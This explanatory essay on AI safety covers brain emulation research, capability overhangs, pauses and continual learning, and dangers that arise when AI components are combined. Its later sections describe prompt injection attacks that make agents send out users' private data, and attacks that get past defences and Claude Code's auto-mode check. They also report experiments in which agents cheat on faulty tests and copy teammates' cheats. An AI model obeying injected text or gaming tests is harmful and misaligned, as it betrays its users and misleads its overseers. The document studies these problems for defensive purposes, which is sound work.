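Byrnes mostly accepts the essay's conclusion. If someone announced a plan to do emulation research and gave no details, he would guess that the research was harmful, though he would want to ask questions first. But he objects to treating all partial emulations alike. He would judge each piece of research by what it would reveal and who would find it useful.

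This is why he still supports mapping the brain's wiring, which he expects to reveal more about innate drives than about learning. He estimates that the circuits behind these drives contain a few thousand groups of neurons and that researchers characterise about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, but a map could show researchers which groups to study first.

Byrnes also judges research that people defend as good for safety by asking whether developers need the resulting knowledge to build AGI at all. If they do, someone will discover it before AGI arrives, and publishing it early only brings AGI closer. He has complained for years about safety researchers who overlook this. But developers can build AGI without knowing how human kindness works, so people may never learn how it works unless someone deliberately studies it.

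Benson-Tilsen replies that many people have promised a lot of safety for a small acceleration of AI, that the results have been bad, and that funders have failed to tell the good offers from the bad. He compares funders to buyers at a used-car lot that probably has a good car, who should shop elsewhere if they can't tell which one it is.

Byrnes thinks this is an overreaction, like ignoring every warning of disaster because earlier warnings were false. Benson-Tilsen answers that ignoring such warnings is a fairly reasonable starting point, which a good enough argument can overcome. When Byrnes points out that Benson-Tilsen co-wrote a well-known paper on logical induction, a theory of how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics, Benson-Tilsen applies the same standard and says the paper probably should not have been published.

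Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree less than this exchange suggests. Benson-Tilsen says that his essay is not mainly about projects that only map wiring, and that he doesn't know whether such maps would speed up AI. He would also accept some risk from brain-computer interfaces if they offered a good way to make people more intelligent, though he distrusts that kind of trade when others propose it. Byrnes says that nearly everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of AI research describes it in terms that suggest safety, and that most of them are sincere, which is a good argument for Benson-Tilsen's suspicion. Both judge projects case by case, but Benson-Tilsen demands much more evidence before he approves one.

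They also differ because they disagree about how soon AGI will arrive and how much it can be delayed. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to be more than 20 years away, and thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. Byrnes puts the chance of more than 20 years somewhat below 50%, and thinks a long halt to basic research is extremely unlikely. A small acceleration would do more harm if Benson-Tilsen is right, because there would be a long delay for it to shorten. Byrnes would rather start slow projects now, such as a basic map of the human brain by 2040 or 2050, so that people working on alignment later can use the results.

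They also disagree about whether safe research can be useful. Benson-Tilsen suspects that studying rewards is safe because it avoids the hardest question, which is what keeps a mind's values stable as it learns and changes itself. Byrnes replies that nobody solves this problem for the next generation of people before letting them take over. Benson-Tilsen answers that we have good reason to expect other humans to share our values, but no such reason with a newly designed mind. They drop the subject without settling it.

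### Would a complete emulation help?

The essay assumes that finishing would be very valuable. Binder doubts this, largely because of timing. He quotes a guess by Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, that a first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but could take 20 to 50 years longer. Binder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 10. Even if AGI did the intellectual work, it would probably take more than a year to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a human brain.

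Binder estimates that the emulation would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost $40,000 an hour, and run at one to five times human speed. At those speeds, it would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional for the same amount of thinking. Other AI systems would be far cheaper and easier to improve, so Binder thinks emulations would be useful only if governments stopped AGI development long enough for them to be built.

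Binder thinks the partial results are also nearly harmless. An appendix estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. Binder notes in the LessWrong version that Claude wrote most of the appendices.

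This doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, because the estimate averages over research, most of which will fail, while the essay is about research that gets far enough to copy something powerful. Past contributions from neuroscience are also weak evidence about that case, since nobody has yet been able to copy much of a brain.

Binder's own figures may support the essay's conclusion, because the estimated benefit is small. Binder gives a 1% chance that emulations turn out to be useful and that a halt allows time to build them. In that case, having them before the halt collapsed would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and $100 million would raise the chance of having them in time by 0.3 points. Multiplied together, these figures give a reduction in risk of about three in a million. If an extra year of safety work before AGI would cut the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8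 days of that work would add about 22 in a million. The harm would be about seven times the benefit, though both would be tiny.

Both the hope for complete emulation and the fear of partial emulation depend on the brain having abilities that AI systems lack. A commenter tells Benson-Tilsen that AI companies are improving their models without brain research, so leaks hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen replies that the case for emulation would then fail too, because an emulated person is supposed to do something that AI can't. If AI continues to advance without help from neuroscience, partial emulations will become less dangerous and complete ones less useful.

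### How far emulation has come

Human emulation is probably still near the bottom of Benson-Tilsen's scale. Scientists have known the complete wiring of a small worm for nearly four decades. The most advanced simulation of the worm reproduces basic movements, but according to Binder it cannot learn and does not represent any particular worm. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls the male fly map the largest brain map to date. That map covers about 166,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has 86 billion. Nobody has a complete map of a mouse brain.

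Some claims about brain emulation have already gone beyond what the science supports. In spring 2026 a startup called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly searching for banana, and people on social media announced that scientists had uploaded a fly. Zeleznikow-Johnston rejected this in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, and Mineault rejected the same claim again in September, after the Minecraft and Beat Saber demonstrations. No agreed test exists to settle such arguments, and a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says scientists have no consensus on what a "good enough" emulation is. A project could therefore believe it had finished when it was still in the dangerous range.

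The newest large project relies heavily on machine learning. Stanford University plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). MRI scans of brain activity show details of about a tenth of a millimetre, thousands of times too coarse to separate individual connections. Binder doubts that anyone can infer the brain's learning rules from such data, because many different rules would produce the same overall activity. The model may learn to predict what brains do without reproducing much of how they do it. It is therefore a poor route to a faithful emulation, and probably also a poor source of brain algorithms for AI companies.

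### Does the argument apply to other AI?

Most AI developers are not copying brains, but several of the premises still apply to them. AI abilities improve unevenly, and developers can sell a useful system long before anyone understands its motives. Developers also reuse one another's published methods. Benson-Tilsen sees the same dilemma in alignment research. He thinks researchers who avoided the ideas that lead to AGI learned too little to align an AGI, while those who worked on these ideas in public helped speed up AI.

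The premise about machine learning needs adjusting, because training can also give a system its human character. In emulation, that character comes from copying and training then dilutes it, whereas language models acquire it in training by imitating what people write. Only the later, reward-based stages of their training resemble the gap-filling that Benson-Tilsen describes.

Brain emulation differs from other ways of building AI mainly in what happens when the system is finished. A perfect copy of a decent person would have that person's values as well as their abilities, so completing the abilities would also complete much of the safety work. An AI system built in another way could match people at every task and still have motives that nobody understood. The argument about emulation may still show that such a system is dangerous when partly built, but it does not show that the finished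 system would be safe.

Brain emulation is also more likely than AI to stall halfway, because it has few researchers and little money. AI companies have hundreds of billions of dollars and strong commercial reasons to build whatever ability is missing. They are more likely to complete a general system quickly, before the safety work is finished, than to stop at a partial one.

Byrnes's test for safety research does transfer, because it depends only on whether developers need the knowledge to build AGI. But it is hard to pass, because much of the work that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, so companies would probably do it anyway. Research passes more easily if developers could build a working product without it, but that also makes it harder to get them to pay for it.

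## What happens when a missing part is added late?

AI companies are unlikely to leave a profitable component missing for long. When one of them adds it, the effect depends on how far the other components have advanced in the meantime. A single neglected component can limit the whole system for years while the others build up unused capability, known as an overhang. Once the missing component is added, the system's overall capability may rise within months by as much as it would otherwise have risen over several years.

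Suppose a system can do only what its weakest component allows. In this example, which uses invented numbers, its computing power and algorithms start at 10 points and gain 10 points a year. Its scaffolding either keeps up or stays at 10 points through year 3.

| Year | Ability if scaffolding keeps pace | Ability if scaffolding arrives complete in year 4 | Ability if scaffolding gains 20 points a year from year 4 |
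|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 7 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If scaffolding keeps pace, ability never rises by more than 10 points in a year. If it instead arrives complete in year 4, people have weaker AI for the first three years and then face four years of progress, a rise of 40 points, in a single year.

Late parts seldom arrive complete, though. If scaffolding starts late and improves steadily, ability grows at twice the usual rate for three years rather than jumping suddenly, then slows down again when the overhang runs out. Components can also partly substitute for one another. For example, a large enough model can do some sums without a calculator. Real overhangs should therefore be smaller than the one in the table.

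### Chips, algorithms and untapped models

Computing power accumulates when companies buy more chips than they can use well, or when a rule stops them from using the chips for training. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments have some chance of tracking these stockpiles.

Unused algorithms are harder to track. They accumulate when researchers find better training methods that nobody has tried in a large run. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that such methods can leak or that rivals can steal them.

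A finished model may also have abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. Of the unused capacity that can build up before a missing part is added, this is the cheapest to put to use, because the developer has already paid for the training. If the developer has published the model, anyone who downloads it can try to draw these abilities out. A company that keeps a finished model private creates a similar surprise for the public, which sees none of the new abilities until the release.

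These stocks can multiply one another, because some algorithms save far more computation in a large training run than in a small one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was worth a sixfold increase in training computation at about 10¹⁵ operations and a 28-fold increase at 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolate to 91-fold at the scale people were using when the transformer appeared in 2017. If researchers had invented it some years later, when companies had more chips, it would probably have caused a bigger jump.

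### The case for building agents early

If adding missing parts late causes jumps in capability, building a neglected part early may be safer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger language models. Christiano reasoned that if they were investing only millions in turning those models into agents, a small extra investment could greatly improve the whole system. He called this "dry tinder" because investment would grow quickly as soon as agents began to look profitable.

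He guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day in 2023, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later, since later investors would find the easy improvements already made. He also guessed that a day is about twice as valuable once AI is very powerful. By then researchers can study real failures, and governments pay more attention. If r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day compared with a present one, then

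net benefit = r × v − 1

With Christiano's figures, the result is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so faster work on agents neither helps nor harms. He thought any value of r from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable, which gives results ranging from a loss of one day to a gain equivalent to 0.8 days. This was one reason he was ambivalent. He strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety, partly because AI companies would make the same improvements anyway.

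Some people believe r is negative, because faster progress now builds momentum for even faster progress later. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against this, but he admitted the question was not straightforward.

His calculation also leaves out what agents do in the meantime. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that could write phishing emails and a model connected to robotic equipment for making chemicals. Such additions are cheap, so many more people can make them than can train a leading model. Models from several companies have since broken into outside computer systems. If agents become common a year earlier, the world faces this state risk for an extra year.

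Another reason Christiano liked agents was that in 2023 they worked through steps people could read. He thought this was a safer way to reach a given level of ability than training a larger, more opaque model. This reason has weakened because companies have since improved agents largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards results and does not guarantee readable steps.

The overhang argument for speeding up agents has weakened too. Christiano expected that speeding up work in areas that already attract heavy investment would do little or nothing to slow later progress, and agents are now a major commercial product. By the same reasoning, early work would make more sense today on a component that investors still neglect.

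His main recommendation has held up better. He wanted evaluators to measure what agents could do and publish the results, and guessed that the benefits would be five to ten times the harm from any acceleration. If existing models turned out to be transformative with the right agent design, he thought it would be most important to notice this and slow down the training of larger models. Evaluators can look for this kind of overhang without releasing the agents they build, although publishing a result may reveal part of the design.

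### How large late additions have been

Davidson and colleagues looked at additions that developers had made to finished models by 2023, and expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model that has the addition, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without it. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3's training used more than 20 times as much computation. The gain on those tests was therefore over 20.

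| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on several tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent that divides up a task and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
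| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the additions they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. They took the results from other people's papers and are not confident in any single figure. Many of the additions also help with only one kind of task, whereas extra training tends to help with nearly everything.

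Scaffolding still makes a large difference on some tests, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but the difference can be small on programming tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each model's success rate varied by no more than eight percentage points, but the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found cases in which a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

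A likely explanation is that scaffolding helps most when it supplies something other scaffolds lack. OpenAI's scaffolding preserved more of what Astra had learned from earlier moves, whereas ordinary programming scaffolds all provide roughly the same tools. More effort with the same tools may not help much either. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), an evaluator at the testing organisation METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, and the length of task it could complete barely changed.

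Reasoning training has probably been the most important late addition since 2023. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to work through problems at length before answering. Pretraining loss measures the model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects to using loss alone to limit AI progress because it does not measure whatever reinforcement learning adds.

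Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports this with scores on an Anthropic index that combines many tests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The differences among OpenAI's models were larger, according to a table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, had a much better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. The comparison is rough because the models took the tests under different settings.

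Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly concludes from OpenAI's figures that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. In those figures, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

This looks like an overhang, in which pretrained models could do much more than anyone had gotten them to do. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to agree, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, reasoning training should give smaller returns as it exhausts what pretraining supplied. But if reinforcement learning creates new ability, it could keep adding more.

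The speed of progress offers some evidence. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI ability began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that the rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it adopted large-scale reasoning training, although many people attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI programming tools.

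Both companies' scores rose gradually, as in the last column of the table of invented numbers, where a late part improves gradually and ability grows twice as fast. In that column, growth also slows once the overhang runs out, but nostalgebraist sees no such slowdown yet. The lack of a slowdown fits the view that reinforcement learning creates new ability, but OpenAI may instead have been adding to the overhang as it was used up.

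Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Improvement in measured ability has sped up much less. The newest models may therefore have a growing amount of untapped ability, but it is too early to say. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own computer code, and some of the change may be an artefact of that sample.

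### Better algorithms or more computing power?

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in AI ability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. Early in 2025, Anthropic said in a statement published by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell below that level but that future models would be much bigger. Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments.

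Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly algorithms improve. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models master them, so the researchers first put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's ability, D is a test's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so the researchers can compare models that have no test in common.

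Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimate that algorithms became about sixfold more efficient each year, so developers could reach the same ability a year later with a sixth of the training computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three lower estimates, which range from slightly under threefold to fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues' method reduces each model to one number, so it cannot show whether a model lacks a particular component.

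AI that can do AI research would differ from other late additions because it could improve the other parts. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson pointed out that research labour would suddenly become plentiful while computing power stayed about the same. He imagined one AI researcher that needs three months to write three papers, which make it possible to run two such researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the pair finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows.

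Evidence from image recognition suggested that each doubling took slightly less than twice the effort of the one before, which is close enough to twice that progress in the real case could either speed up or slow down. Davidson thought the strongest argument against expecting very fast progress was the need for large, slow experiments, which more researchers cannot replace.

### What would accumulate during a pause?

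If governments stopped large training runs for two years but allowed chip production and algorithm research to continue, companies could still improve their existing models through later training and scaffolding. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that this work could turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

During a two-year pause in large training runs, chips and untried algorithms would accumulate. Davidson reported in 2023 that the computation used to train the most powerful models was growing about fourfold a year. Kaplan's figures suggest slower growth since then, at least at Anthropic. But if the chips available for a large run quadrupled each year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the first run after the pause would have 4² × 3² = 144 times the effective computing power of the last run before it.

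Even that figure could be too low, because some algorithms work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one. Researchers limited to small runs would barely notice the benefit. If they kept the method anyway, they would get the fourfold gain when the pause ended.

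The main objection to this picture is that a pause would also slow chip production and research. Companies build data centres partly to train stronger models, and a pause would remove that reason, though they would still need chips to serve their customers. Researchers who could not test ideas at full scale would discard some good ideas and waste time on bad ones. If chips and algorithms both advanced at half the usual pace, each would double half as many times, and the stock would grow 12-fold instead of 144-fold.

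This has a lasting effect on how long the pause delays AI. Suppose AI would gain one point of ability each month without the pause but gains none during the two-year pause, and companies then need six months to use up the stock.

| Level of ability | Month reached without a pause | Month reached after a pause with a full stock | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 26 | 16 months |
| 20 | 20 | 28 | 8 months |
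| 30 | 30 | 30 | None |

With a full stock, the pause delays weak AI by more than a year but does not delay strong AI. This is a poor trade if Christiano is right that time is more valuable when AI is powerful. The world also passes through all 30 levels in six months instead of 30 months. If the stock builds up at half speed, the companies recover only 12 of the 24 months and stay a year behind the old trend from then on.

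Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, but they think this makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Governments could also keep the limit in place or lift it gradually, so that companies never use the whole overhang at once. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, so that less accumulates.

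Such a limit would matter a lot if algorithms account for most progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80%. Algorithms are also much harder to count than chips, so regulators would find it easiest to restrict chips, the less important source of progress.

### Learning after release

Continual learning is probably the largest component still missing from current systems, which depend mostly on workarounds such as saved notes and searches of stored text. These can be powerful. Davidson and colleagues found that one method of looking up stored text improved results on one word-prediction test as much as a 43-fold increase in training computation would, though it helped less on other tests. But an agent that keeps a note about a mistake has to reread it every time, and it does not become generally better at its job.

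Today AI models do most of their learning when a company trains a new version, which it releases some months later. If a model could learn while people used it, the copies already at work would form an overhang. Suppose a company has 10,000 copies doing different jobs and finds a way to combine what they learn. In one week, the shared model would gain about 190 years of experience. Nobody knows whether the lessons would combine that well, since learning one job can interfere with another. But the company would already have the chips, copies and customers, so even an imperfect method could soon have a large effect.

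Many safety tests rely on the model in use being the one that testers examined. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some companies decide in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, then test for those abilities when deciding whether to develop or release a model. In one such test, novices try to carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the groups shows how much the model helps at the time of the test. If the model then spent a month learning from laboratory scientists, the result could be out of date.

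Tests of a model's conduct have the same weakness. A model that refuses dangerous requests at release could learn from its users to grant them, or learn that people reward confident reports more than honest ones. Faults would also become harder to repair. At present, all copies of a model have the same faults, so developers can reproduce a fault and correct it in every copy. Copies that had learned from different users might each have different faults.

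Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer to allow for improvements after release. If an ability became dangerous at 70 points and later improvements might add 15, the developer would introduce safeguards at 55. This works when developers can estimate how much later improvements will add. With continual learning, the gain depends on what the model encounters and how long it keeps learning, so it is hard to know how large the buffer should be.

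Christiano's reasoning suggests building a weak form of continual learning early, while there are fewer model copies and chips, so that testers can practise on it. But if the method were published, developers who did no such testing could use it too. A company could reduce the risk in its own products by limiting how much a model may learn before testers examine it again, and by keeping earlier versions to return to. Continual learning would then work like a series of small releases, and would lose some of the speed that makes it valuable.

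## Can parts that are safe alone be dangerous together?

A component can pass every test on its own and still create a danger once developers connect it to others. Perrow and Leveson described accidents of this kind in older machines. A single part, such as a boiler, can be the obvious source of danger, but some hazards arise only from several parts together, each harmless alone.

### Three abilities that allow theft

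The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three abilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data, such as email or company files
- exposure to text that strangers can write, such as web pages or incoming messages
- a way to send information out

Language models follow instructions they find in text, and they cannot reliably tell who wrote them. A stranger can therefore hide an instruction in a web page or a message, an attack that Willison named prompt injection. An agent that can read outside text, access the user's private data and send data out may obey the instruction and send the private data to the stranger.

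Without any one of these abilities, the theft fails. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that reads only its owner's files never meets the stranger's instruction. An agent that cannot send anything out may be fooled but cannot hand over the data. If a, b and c each equal 1 when the agent has an ability and 0 when it does not, then

theft is possible only if a × b × c = 1

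Only one of the eight combinations meets this condition. Testers who tried each ability alone and then every pair would find no theft.

People may blame any harm on whichever ability developers add last. If web access comes last, it will look like the cause, even though it was harmless in an agent without access to private files.

The agent with all three abilities is itself incomplete, so the fact that an agent with only two cannot commit the theft does not show that a partial system is safer than a complete one. A human secretary also reads strangers' letters, handles private files and sends out post, and this mostly works because secretaries know whom they work for. The agent cannot reliably distinguish the people it works for from strangers, so its abilities have advanced faster than the matching safety work.

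Developers may never be able to build that missing part. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which people typed database commands into web forms. Developers stopped that attack by making the database treat anything from a form as data rather than as commands. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C advises designers to use ordinary software rules to limit what an agent can do. For example, while a model is processing a stranger's email, it should have only the privileges that the stranger would have. In June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, a software security organisation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt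 Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

Filters that look for hidden instructions help less than their scores suggest. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and an attacker tries 100 wordings. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. Attackers can also learn from failure. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) summarises a test of 12 published defences, most of which had let almost no attacks through when first tested. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

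### A rule about combinations

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things in one session: read untrustworthy material, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

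| Agent | Properties it keeps | What the designers restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Reads the web and knows the user's private details | It needs the user's approval for every booking or payment, and opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Research assistant | Reads the web and fills in forms | It works in an isolated browser with little private information |
| Company programmer | Uses and changes internal systems | It reads only material from trusted authors |

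An agent can also switch between pairs. It might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal files.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changing things, so it includes an attacker who gets an agent to delete files without stealing anything. Willison welcomed this but objected that Meta's diagram called every pair of properties "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even with no private data. A Meta security researcher replied that the second property covers any system that matters, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The rule therefore depends on designers judging correctly which systems matter.

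Human supervision is also a weak substitute for leaving a property out of a system. Willison reports an experiment for Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

Anthropic's automated check would have blocked 89% of those commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the check. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and the test covered only the attacks that the testers tried. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes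 an attack that a security researcher reported later that August, which he said worked 80% of the time.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter alternative, an optional setting that limits outgoing requests, which means losing some useful features. The model can still be tricked by a hidden instruction, but ordinary software restricts how data can leave. Willison approves, though he infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect users against a determined attacker.

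Companies have promptly fixed nearly all the thefts that researchers demonstrated in their products, but they have less control when users connect tools from different makers. Each maker may have tested its own tool carefully, but the user may be the first to combine all three abilities, and probably won't know that doing so is dangerous.

### General ability from many agents

The parts of a dangerous combination can also be whole agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is a general AI system. They call the result patchwork AGI, an idea that builds on Eric Drexler's proposal for separate AI services.

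In their example, several agents produce a financial report. One agent divides up the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes the summary. Together they can analyse a company's finances, which none of them could do alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to form because specialists are cheaper. Few businesses will pay for the strongest model when a weaker one is good enough, so developers build many agents for particular jobs. Scaffolding that improves an agent at one job can make it worse at others, which makes agents more specialised. Shared communication standards then let agents find one another and pass on work. People might fill some of the gaps in the agents' abilities, for instance by doing physical tasks for a network that sets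 its own objectives.

The network might gain general ability gradually, as agents with new skills join, or suddenly, if someone introduces a better orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to agents. In the sudden case, the existing agents would be an overhang and the orchestrator would be the missing part. People might not notice the change at first, because no developer would have built or tested the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

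Dividing work among agents could also defeat the safeguards on each one. If someone split a dangerous project into harmless-looking tasks, each specialist agent might pass every safety test and still do its share, because none would see the whole project.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, centred on a controlled market in which agents trade services.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
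|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Separation from the open internet, automatic halts, deposits that agents lose for bad conduct | Agents are valuable only if they can affect the outside world |
| Standards for each agent | Resistance to attack, a reliable way to stop it | Safety checks cost money, so safer agents may lose business |
| Monitoring | Searches for emerging clusters, human overseers who can intervene | Agents may act too fast for people to follow, or stay just below known alarm thresholds |
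| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated computing power | Powerful people, or the network itself, could capture the central authority |

The layers work best if they fail for different reasons. If each one missed a tenth of dangerous events independently, one event in 10,000 would get past all four, but if the same trick defeated every layer, so that they all missed the same events, one in ten would. Such shared failures are more likely if the agents and their automated overseers all run on the same model.

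A network of agents may still be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because overseers can log, slow or block messages between agents but cannot easily inspect or interrupt the reasoning inside one large model.

The hypothesis would look weaker if single models became general and cheap enough to make specialists unnecessary. Recent progress points that way. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours, but the single agent in Mollick's test did much of the work of setting up a small business. One agent with a search tool, a document reader and the ability to run code could probably write the financial report too. If so, the new ability comes from the tools, and dividing the work among four agents adds little.

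Researchers could test this by giving the best single agent the same tools and amount of computing power as the group. If the single agent did equally well on a wide range of tasks, the group would have no special ability. The hypothesis also depends on connecting agents at low cost. Tomašev and colleagues accept that high costs would keep the network sparse and delay any general ability.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a related, testable claim. On one test of causal reasoning, leading models score at least 96% on a safety measure for questions about what they can observe, but only 20% to 75% for questions about what would have happened otherwise. The paper predicts that greater scale or reasoning training alone will not narrow this gap to 10 points or less in any model, whereas adding a layer that coordinates and checks an unchanged model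 should close most of it. One model that narrowed the gap that far through scale or training alone would refute the prediction, but not the patchwork hypothesis, which also relies on specialists being cheaper.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A group of agents can develop both abilities and faults that its members rarely show alone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Vaid (2026) measured one such gap in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent is counted once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing each one's design, sample size and main outcome before it began.

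Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the problem, or cheat by making its code produce the wrong answer that the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. The file marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

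This comparison alone could mislead, because cheats may appear mainly on problems that invite cheating. In later experiments, Vaid therefore controlled what agents saw and changed one thing at a time. A program flagged suspected cheats. Language models then checked every flagged submission and a tenth of the others, without being told which condition an agent was in.

| Change | Model | Share that cheated without it | Share that cheated with it |
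|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat in the file | GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
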